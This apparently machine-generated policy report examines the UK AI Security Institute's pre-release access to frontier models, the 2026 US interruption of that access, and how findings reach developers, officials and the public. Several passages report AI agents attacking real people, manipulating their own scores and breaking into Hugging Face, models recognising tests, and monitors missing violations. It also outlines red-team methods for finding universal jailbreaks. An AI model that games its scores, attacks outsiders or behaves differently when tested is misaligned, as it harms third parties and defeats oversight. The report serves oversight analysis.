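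Developers have their own reasons to give government testers access. These testers may find weaknesses that a company's staff missed, and they have national security knowledge that few companies have. But a developer that agrees for these reasons can change its mind, and in September 2026 the White House showed that a developer's own government can also intervene.

### Memoranda and testing agreements

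The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published memoranda of understanding with several developers. These record shared aims, and UK departments do not normally treat them as legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) states a "shared intention" to work together on the most consequential opportunities of advanced AI. DSIT signed another memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025. In December it agreed a third, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which also covers security and the country's preparedness for "transformative AI".

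By October 2024, four months before the first memorandum, AISI had already run pre-release tests on several models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both referred to voluntary agreements with AISI, but neither published the terms in its account of the work. Readers therefore cannot tell how much notice a company must give before a release, whether it may withdraw a model during a test, or whether AISI may let staff from Dstl or GCHQ use a model that a company has lent AISI.

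### What OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025

The two companies published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and each also covered work with CAISI, AISI's US counterpart. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduced the accounts and confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. AISI and both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but their descriptions of access are specific.

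OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's testing of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. AISI's team looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of its safeguards and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. The team could also read the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations to see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tried again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

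Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. AISI and CAISI tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It also showed them the score its classifiers gave each message, so they could see whether a change of wording had brought them closer to success.

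In October 2024, AISI set out what outside testers need. The companies describe providing much of what is on that list but do not mention some items.

| What AISI wanted in 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals | Provided, with certain guardrails removed | Provided |
| Ability to turn safeguards on and off | OpenAI disabled selected safeguards | Several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected |
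| Ability to fine-tune the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Regular technical discussions | About weekly | Daily contact during critical phases |
| Enough time before release | Work began in May, before the summer's releases; no minimum period given | Testing before release; no length given |
| A promise not to log tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both accounts concern safeguards, so they show little about how AISI tests dangerous capabilities. The companies' openness about safeguard testing is also poor evidence of how they handle capability testing, because the two have different needs for secrecy. Testers usually want the developer to see a jailbreak they find, because the developer has to repair the weakness, but they may want the developer never to see a question written to measure knowledge of weapons.

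Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC. OpenAI described AISI's team as combining skill in attacking AI models with knowledge of biosecurity, which AISI's own staff could supply. Anthropic credited governments with expertise in cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, but it was writing about the British and American governments together. That expertise could equally have come from the British agencies, their American counterparts, or neither.

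### Three things to protect

"Protected testing channel" is a description, not the name of an official programme. It covers any arrangement that keeps three things confidential during a test: the developer's model and trade secrets, the state's secret knowledge, and hazardous results.

The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for the training and could remove its safeguards. The developer also wants to conceal the new model's release date, how good it is and how its safeguards work. Access through a controlled connection exposes much less than handing over the weights, but it still carries risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of outside testing into seven categories, including theft of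 the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, stolen passwords and access that persists after it should have ended.

In a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts and found that developers restrict access because of such worries, which leaves testers without the information they need. The study, which Google supported, covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so it does not assess AISI's security. A government tester is probably better protected than a small non-profit, but it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

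Developers' own security may be no better. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Lending a model to AISI adds another place from which a spy could steal it, but if Irving is right, withholding the model would not make it safe.

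The testing channel must also protect the state's knowledge, including secret questions, marking guides and intelligence about who might attempt an attack. A question can reveal a secret even if the model can't answer it. Suppose a Dstl scientist knows that an impurity ruined the product of an old weapons programme and wants to test whether a model can solve the problem. The question has to describe the impurity, so anyone who reads it learns what the difficulty is.

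Hazardous results include a model's correct instructions for making a weapon, a jailbreak that still works, and a flaw that a model discovers in widely used software. AISI warned in 2024 that testers might also create systems more dangerous than the ones they received, for example by fine-tuning a model, and would have to protect those too.

### Why each side hesitates

Developers normally run their models on their own or rented servers and let testers send questions over the internet. This protects the weights but exposes every question to the company. Encryption protects a question only on its way to the server, because the model has to process the text in readable form. Testers could not send a SECRET question this way, because engineers without clearance might read it.

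AISI suggested non-logging guarantees as one way to protect the integrity of its tests. The developer would promise not to keep records of the questions and answers, which would make it harder to train its next model on AISI's questions. But AISI would have to trust the promise, and an intruder already inside the developer's systems could still copy a question as it arrived.

Developers also have a good reason to keep logs. If someone steals a tester's password, or a tester sends thousands of questions to train a copy of the model on the answers, the developer may be able to find out only by checking the traffic. A guarantee that keeps AISI's questions private therefore makes the developer's model somewhat less secure.

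The opposite arrangement is to put a copy of the model on the government's classified computers. Cleared staff could then ask anything without the developer learning the questions, but the developer would lose physical control of its most valuable asset and have to rely on the government to delete the copy afterwards. A compromise might use isolated machines in a secure room, with a few of the developer's cleared employees keeping the model running. That could protect both sides, but it would take time to set up, and testers often have only a week or two before release. The isolation would also rule out tests that need the open internet.

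Open-weight models avoid much of this problem. An agency can download one, run it on a classified computer and ask it secret questions without anyone's permission. The best of them trail closed models by only a few months on cyber tasks, so an agency could use them to learn what somewhat older closed models could do. No public source confirms that Dstl or GCHQ has done this.

Even if a test is perfectly secure, AISI must still decide what to tell the developer. If a model gives ten possible solutions to a technical problem and a cleared scientist recognises one as correct, AISI might ask the company to block it, but that request would reveal the correct answer to the company. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security.

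### Documented protections

AISI has described its security mainly in general terms. In 2024 it reported that government information security experts had helped it design its systems, that it regularly hired or assigned people to try to break into its development environment, and that it could call on security professionals if something went wrong. It divided staff into groups with different access, listed the members of each group by name, and let people see only what they needed for their work.

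It also used two sets of code names, one for the main AI companies and one for individual tests of unreleased models. A colleague outside the testing team who saw a message about a test would not learn which company was about to release a model. Code names are an easy way to protect such commercial secrets, but they don't hide a model's answers.

Besides vetting its staff, AISI runs agents on virtual machines, which are simulated computers kept apart from its other systems. This separation held during the July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people. AISI responded by cutting off its staff's access to the most capable models, so it evidently controlled which staff could use them.

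The same incident showed that protection depends heavily on how each test is set up. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations but allowed open internet access in this one. Developers also let AISI switch off their cyber filters because they treated it as a trusted testing partner. Better filters and controls in ordinary use would not have contained this test, because it ran without them.

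None of these accounts describes a secure room for testing, computers cleared for SECRET or TOP SECRET material, or a developer's guarantee not to keep logs. AISI may have all three, since it has good reasons to keep some details of its security private.

### The evidence for a classified channel

No public source reviewed here confirms that the UK has a classified channel for testing developers' unreleased models, or that staff at Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC have had direct access to one. Such a channel is plausible because AISI's risk models can depend on highly sensitive information, some of its staff need clearance for TOP SECRET material, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had imagined fine-tuning models on sensitive data.

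All of this is also consistent with a simpler arrangement. Cleared people could read secret files, discuss them in government buildings, write unclassified questions for AISI to send to developers, and judge the answers privately. The developer would never receive a secret, and AISI would not need a classified copy of the model.

AISI's published account of its procedures fits this simpler arrangement better. AISI wrote that it follows government procedures for "commercially sensitive information" and adds its own measures. Departments normally handle such information at OFFICIAL, so AISI's routine tests in 2024 probably ran at that level. The cyber tests of July 2026 had open internet access, so they did not run on a properly isolated classified system. Neither fact rules out a separate channel for a small number of chemical, biological or cyber questions.

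Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company worked on with the US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic had already deployed it to identify nuclear misuse in conversations with Claude, and hoped other developers would copy the approach. The partnership shows that a developer and a weapons agency can cooperate and acknowledge it publicly. A British equivalent would therefore be feasible, but the American case is not evidence that Dstl or GCHQ has one.

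### How AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

The US government had begun to control who could use the most capable models before it intervened over AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. The Department of Commerce had been concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that companies needed government approval to join Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for trusted users. The White House called participation voluntary.

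Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to selected American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without letting AISI test it beforehand. The Financial Times first reported the story. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, but did not explain why AISI had not tested this model before release.

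AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, although it was also restricted to selected US organisations after a government review. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asked why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently. The reason may be a White House request, or that Anthropic and AISI had both paused some cyber testing in the last weeks before the launch, after that summer's incidents. The pauses cannot fully explain the difference, because American testers received Mythos 5.1 and AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week.

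The loss mattered even though a closely related model, Fable 5.1, was soon available to the public. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but its safeguards block some of the sensitive cyber and biological work that Mythos 5.1 does for approved researchers. AISI could study Fable 5.1 as a customer, but would have had to get past those safeguards to learn the model's full capabilities. It had also missed the period before release, when a developer can most easily act on what testers find.

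### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and the responses to it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security policy. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. The official added that the US did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

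The reason makes sense, because if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, American agencies may want time to repair their own systems before more people can use it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the same aim. But AISI's testers are a small group in an allied government, and their findings might have helped with the repairs. The official also assumed that the companies would share the models eventually, which suggests a delay rather than a permanent ban.

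The claim that this was existing policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested both Mythos 5 and Astra that summer, which would fit the policy only if US agencies had finished reviewing those models first. Otherwise, either the policy was new or officials had made exceptions. None of the reports settles this. They also omit the date of the request, so it is unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of it.

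It is also unclear which models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched these models on 22 September, so the public was already using them when Politico published its story. The request may have kept AISI from testing them before launch, or it may have concerned versions with fewer safeguards or future models. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reports clearly identify as one AISI did not receive.

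### The reversal and its sources

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and said access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been restored. Earlier reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request had also covered Google DeepMind, or the Telegraph was listing the companies that normally work with AISI.

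A Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change more cautiously. It reported that American developers "can" give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration. The change removed an obstacle but did not oblige any company to share a model. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by publication.

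Much of what is known about the episode comes from unnamed sources, and many later articles repeat the same few original reports.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; Anthropic's statement that only US organisations had it; AISI's director, who acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Politico's unnamed sources; an unnamed British official, who confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
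| The purpose was to secure US systems first | One unnamed senior US official |
| Anthropic complied | Politico's judgement that it appeared to have agreed; Anthropic declined to comment |
| OpenAI complied | Not established; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The US reversed its decision | The Telegraph; no immediate response from Trump's representatives |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | The Telegraph |

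The request is well supported, because officials from both governments described or confirmed it, though anonymously. The evidence for the reversal is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri later stated that access returned after 17 days, but this adds little because they cited the Telegraph. Their figure is the time between two newspaper reports, and the real interruption could have been longer or shorter. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least the 40 days between its launch and the Telegraph's report, unless Anthropic supplied it privately. The reports do not identify any model that AISI received as a result of the reversal.

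### Whether intelligence ties protected access

The UK and the US share signals intelligence more closely than almost any other two countries, under an agreement that dates from 1946. GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), are at the centre of that relationship. If any foreign government could expect early access to American models, it would be the British one, which raises the question of whether these ties protected AISI's access.

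The intelligence alliance and the formal links between the two countries' testing institutes did not stop the White House from making its request or prevent the interruption. In a 2025 technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, the two governments had promised to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including through staff exchanges. NIST, the US standards agency that housed CAISI, confirmed that the two institutes had also worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

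The alliance may still have shortened the interruption. GCHQ could have assured the NSA that AISI would keep a model safe, or explained how AISI's tests would help both countries, and officials would have little reason to publish such a conversation. But Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to a minister's lobbying and did not mention GCHQ. According to the same article, the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned British ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI, but there is no sign that this warning was part of the argument with Washington.

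AISI's earlier access to Mythos 5 is slightly better evidence for the alliance's influence, because most foreigners could not use that model. But the US may have made an exception because AISI was an experienced tester, because Anthropic asked for one, or because AISI already had the model when the restrictions began. The alliance would look more important if testing institutes in other Five Eyes countries had kept access in September, or regained it sooner than those in Japan or France, but the reports mention only the UK.

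The NSA can pass its own intelligence to GCHQ, but the models belong to private companies, and the agencies' close relationship gives neither of them the right to lend those models. The request also came from a White House office. On the available record, the alliance did not guarantee AISI's access, and nobody has publicly shown that it helped restore that access.

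## Who receives the findings and what is published

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives developers, officials, allied governments and the public different versions of its findings. Its research agenda listed three ways its research should have an effect: keeping governments informed, turning findings into international standards, and helping developers make their models safer. The list did not include informing the public, although AISI publishes a good deal.

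### Developers

Developers probably receive the most detailed findings about their own safeguards, because they have to fix any weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were in weekly or daily contact with AISI in 2025, so findings could reach their engineers within days or hours. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI's work with the two companies on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

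Less is known about how AISI reports dangerous capabilities. It could give a company a score and a short explanation, and withhold the questions, the marking guide and any intelligence. That would protect the test, but the company would have to take the result partly on trust. AISI publishes technical reports on some of its tests, but it is unclear whether the developer gets the same document or a fuller one.

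Developers decide for themselves what to do with findings. In its factsheet on the Trends Report, the UK government claimed that AISI's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gave no example of a company that had delayed or changed a release.

Companies also draw their own conclusions from the evidence. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during AISI's cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have realised they were being tested, which would be much less reassuring. Someone who read only one side's account might not know that the question was open.

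### Ministers and national security partners

In its research agenda, AISI calls its work with governments "state awareness", which focuses on policymakers in the UK, the US government and national security partners. AISI also names Dstl and the NCSC as partners in the agenda, so the agencies that help it understand threats are presumably also among the first to receive its findings.

Some of this sharing happens in exercises, in which officials typically work through an imagined crisis. According to Beaumont, AISI held several of these in 2025, as well as briefings, for national security partners and other parts of government. They were meant to prepare officials for new AI capabilities and speed up coordination in an emergency. He didn't describe the scenarios or name the partners. He quoted the head of MI5 on the need to think now about future threats, but that is at most a hint that MI5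 took part. Officials learn less about any one model from an exercise than from a test report, but an exercise can show whether they would know what to do with a worrying result.

AISI has also had a direct channel to the Prime Minister. In December 2025 the UK government described Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Someone with both jobs can pass on a result in conversation, leaving no document to publish.

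Ministers can act on a finding within days. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders in an open letter dated 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models were becoming capable of cyber work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions AISI's result alongside the ministers' letter, and notes that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote to the Financial Times at the same time. The letters followed so soon after AISI's post that officials had probably seen the result before the public did.

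It is harder to judge how much detail officials receive. Staff with the right clearance could see hazardous results in full, and a specialist at Dstl or the NCSC could use them. A minister is more likely to need a summary of a page or two. Andy Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI would be a natural place for ministers to discuss AISI's findings, but the Prime Minister's Office mentioned no role for AISI when it announced the committee on 30 November.

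MPs have had to wait longer than ministers. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked in July to meet the institute and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

### Allied governments

AISI works more closely with the United States than with other countries. In its research agenda, AISI put the US government in the small group it focuses on and described its contact with other governments as broad engagement. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have tested the same companies' safeguards and published a joint result on the Chinese model Kimi K3. American officials presumably learn the findings of such joint work as soon as British officials do.

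AISI seems to share mostly methods with a wider audience. In 2025 the international network of testing institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Beaumont described its work as the science of AI measurement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. A country with Inspect can test a public model itself without relying on AISI's score, but it would still lack AISI's private questions and its access to unreleased models.

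On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of AISI. His office added that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Helping a country to test models does not necessarily mean giving it the results. AISI might need a developer's permission to tell a foreign government about an unreleased model, but the terms of its testing agreements are not public. GCHQ could also pass classified findings to its Five Eyes partners through its own channels, without a public record.

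### Posts, the Trends Report and system cards

The public learns about AISI's tests mainly from AISI's posts on particular models, from the Frontier AI Trends Report and from the developers' system cards.

| Form | Written by | Models | Detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, sometimes with a technical report | AISI | Named | Method, scores and limitations of a particular test | Six days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview; at least ten days after the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra |
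| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI | Mostly treated as a group | Trends from two years of testing | December 2025, covering models released up to October 2025 |
| Passage in a system card | The developer | Named | Usually a few sentences | Usually when the model is released |

Posts that name a model are the most useful for checking the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test that AISI ran before OpenAI released the model. AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so the agents could not reach anyone real. It ran the test with OpenAI's cyber filters off and compared the results with those of two earlier OpenAI models. It published a technical report with the post, so critics can see what it did and dispute its conclusions.

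Even these detailed publications can obscure the agencies' part. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its Zero Energy network as "security design reviewed" in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but does not name the reviewer there. The accompanying post credits the NCSC with a consulting role. AISI's web page for the paper lists its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as the author and names no individuals. Someone who read only that page would not know that any part of GCHQ had been involved.

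AISI also reported quickly on its own mistake, publishing an account and a full technical report a week after it discovered the incident of July 2026. It had unusually strong reasons to be quick and open, because outsiders had been targeted and could have described the incident themselves. AISI is unlikely to publish a result about weapons as quickly.

AISI presented the Trends Report as its first public analysis of the trends it had observed, meant to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding. According to Beaumont, AISI had by then tested more than 30 models. Combining results keeps company secrets and hazardous details confidential, and several years of scores show the direction of progress better than a single test. Leung called the report the most robust public evidence so far from any government body on how quickly AI was advancing.

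The disadvantage is that readers mostly learn how "the best models" performed, which doesn't let them compare two companies or check whether a particular product was tested. A result for the best models also goes out of date as soon as a better one appears.

In a system card, the developer chooses what to tell the public about AISI's work. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 briefly reports that AISI and CAISI both evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards. It doesn't include scores for the capability tests, the number of questions or a comparison with human experts. It gives more detail on safeguards, reporting that AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals but that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. AISI also found one that got past every layer of protection, which OpenAI was still fixing.

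Anthropic disclosed less in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. It said that AISI and its US counterpart had tested the model before release for catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous behaviour, but it didn't include the results. Neither company's passage names Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC. Both cards are more than a year old, and the arrangement they describe has since grown.

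OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary from 21 November, has a contents list showing separate sections on biological threats, cyber threats and the danger of AI improving itself, which are all parts of OpenAI's own assessment of its model. AISI published its Zero Energy results for the same model on 1 December. A reader who wants AISI's judgement in its own words has to look for AISI's publications, and there may be none on chemical and biological tests of a newly released model.

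### The letter of 29 November 2026

One piece of AISI's advice to a prime minister is public in full. De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to Burnham, dated Sunday 29 November 2026, is about using AI to build better AI. Researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it ran without any human involvement. Burnham's office published the letter the following afternoon, ten minutes after a press release on the same subject. Burnham, who had asked AISI to publish the letter, gave evidence to MPs on the Liaison Committee that day.

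De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might emerge only once it was already under way. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

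The fullest press summary of their evidence is ai-monitor's German-language *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Much of the evidence came from the companies. OpenAI calculated that for every day a researcher worked, they directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic estimated that AI models led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

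About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people reviewed about 50 of them. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

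AISI contributed results from its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although AISI had tried to disguise this. When AISI used it to monitor another model, it missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the other model's explanations made its violations look acceptable. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI also included its estimates of how fast cyber capabilities were growing. Those estimates were already public.

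These figures are strong evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research and that human oversight has not kept up, but weaker evidence about what happens next. A company decides for itself what counts as a model "leading" a piece of research, and a higher share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, acknowledges that progress could slow as well as speed up. The primer also links the subject to weapons, because faster AI research could bring forward the skills needed for cyber-attacks or biological misuse and leave less time to test for them.

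None of these accounts of the letter attributes any of the evidence to Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC. Reporters could have left out a passing mention, but the evidence they describe came from developers, an American non-profit and AISI's own tests, and did not require secret knowledge. The NCSC's figure on AI-assisted attacks, which Burnham gave to the same committee, was about a different danger.

The letter is probably a poor guide to AISI's confidential advice. Burnham had already discussed the subject with AISI, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. The letter was published as part of a planned announcement, so de Zoete and Burnikell may well have written it for the public as much as for him. Advice on whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent would have to include details that no government would publish.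 The letter shows that AISI's directors can give a prime minister an alarming judgement, and that he can publish it within a day.

### The reasons for withholding results

AISI wrote in its research agenda that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive. It added in a note that the agenda would not cover its work on dual-use science in detail. AISI did not explain which parts were sensitive or why, but there are good reasons for some secrecy.

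The most obvious reason to withhold results is that they can be dangerous. If AISI reported that a particular model gave the best advice on one difficult step of a weapons project, it would tell an attacker which model to use and which step to ask about. Publishing only a score reveals much less than publishing the questions, but a score can still show which model is most useful. The argument for withholding results is strongest while people can still use the model without effective safeguards. For an open-weight model, it may always apply, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

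Publication can also spoil a test, because developers could train their models on the questions. Detailed descriptions of AISI's methods are likely to end up in training data too, and could help later models distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, AISI's results would be too reassuring. Given the 85% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, this is a serious reason to keep new test designs private.

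AISI also sees developers' secrets, including unreleased models and the inner workings of safeguards. A company that could not trust AISI to keep them confidential might refuse it access to the next model. It also makes sense to wait until a company has fixed a jailbreak before publishing a description of it.

These reasons justify withholding different things for different lengths of time. Company secrets are a reason to withhold results until the model is released, and a jailbreak is a reason to withhold them until it is fixed. Neither is a reason to withhold a result for years. The details can remain dangerous indefinitely, but that does not obviously prevent AISI from disclosing that it ran a test. If AISI cites only sensitivity every time, outsiders can't tell which of these limits applies.

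### What silence costs

If AISI publishes nothing about a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, it may have found nothing worrying, or something so worrying that it told only ministers and the company. The company may have objected to publication, or staff may not have had time to write up the result. AISI may also never have had the model, as happened before the release of Mythos 5.1. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about that case in the Commons. Davey could ask because the Financial Times had reported it. Without a leak or newspaper report, the public might have assumed from the lack of a result that nothing was wrong.

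To keep a worrying result secret, AISI also has to withhold some reassuring ones. Suppose it tests ten models for help with weapons and finds a serious problem in two. If it published the other eight results, anyone could identify the two dangerous models by elimination. If it published only four of the eight, readers who knew that two models were dangerous could narrow them down to the remaining six. If it published none, those readers would know only that each of the ten had a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. GCHQ neither confirms nor denies its activities for the same reason.

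This means AISI's silence gives little reason to be either alarmed or reassured. It also means a general policy of secrecy can be reasonable even if most of the withheld results are unremarkable.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests. AISI disclosed that a configuration error gave the models an advantage on Zero Energy, so readers can adjust their view of the result. It has also disclosed that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A withheld test of chemical knowledge could have similar faults, such as a marking guide that rewards the wrong answer. Security-cleared scientists at Dstl could catch them, but the public does not know whether anyone asks them to.

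AISI could reduce these drawbacks without releasing anything hazardous by publishing a list of the models it had tested, with the dates and general subjects of the tests, after each model's release. The list would show whether AISI had tested a model for chemical, biological or cyber risks, but it would not reveal which models were dangerous if every entry had the same form whatever the result. It could also record whether specialists from another government body had reviewed each test, without naming them or their employer. Developers might dislike a public record of how late they gave AISI access. Some officials might also worry that attackers would look for subjects AISI had not tested, though a list of general subjects would give attackers little help.

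## What Parliament, information law and outside critics can establish

On 14 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered two written parliamentary questions about AI and weapons of mass destruction. His answers are the clearest official account of who is responsible if AISI finds that a model could help someone make such a weapon.

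### Who judges a dangerous result

An MP had asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan replied that the Home Office, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence jointly managed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "including defining thresholds for harm". His department, which then contained AISI, did not set thresholds in other departments' areas, but AISI's research supported the departments that set them.

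Narayan did not name a lead department or say whether the four departments had set any thresholds, so they may have a detailed secret list or none at all. His answer covered weapons but not cyber-attacks. No minister has publicly said who is responsible for the thresholds for cyber-attacks.

The other question was how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought posed a serious risk of this kind. Narayan replied that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use". He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents. He added that AISI works in partnership with developers.

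None of this would stop a company from releasing a model. A company that loses its government contracts can still sell its model to everyone else, and the laws against chemical and biological weapons apply to the people who make or hold them, not to the company whose model they used for advice.

If AISI told the Home Office that an unreleased model could get a novice past the hardest stage of a weapons project, and officials there and in the Ministry of Defence agreed that the risk was too high, they could show the developer their evidence, as far as secrecy allowed, and ask it to wait. They could also ask Washington for help or warn the public. But the developer could still release the model if it believed its safeguards were good enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action if public and company assessments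 of safety differ. The lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment was one of ten gaps it identified.

The voluntary system has had some success. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with many vulnerabilities that AISI found before they released their models. This is good evidence that companies will repair safeguards, but weaker evidence of what they would do if no repair worked, because cancelling a launch costs far more than adding a filter.

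Ministers have not decided whether to change the law. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister in the same department, was asked about mandatory testing before release. She promised AI legislation but did not commit to making testing mandatory. Narayan mentioned no new legislation in his answers six months later. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

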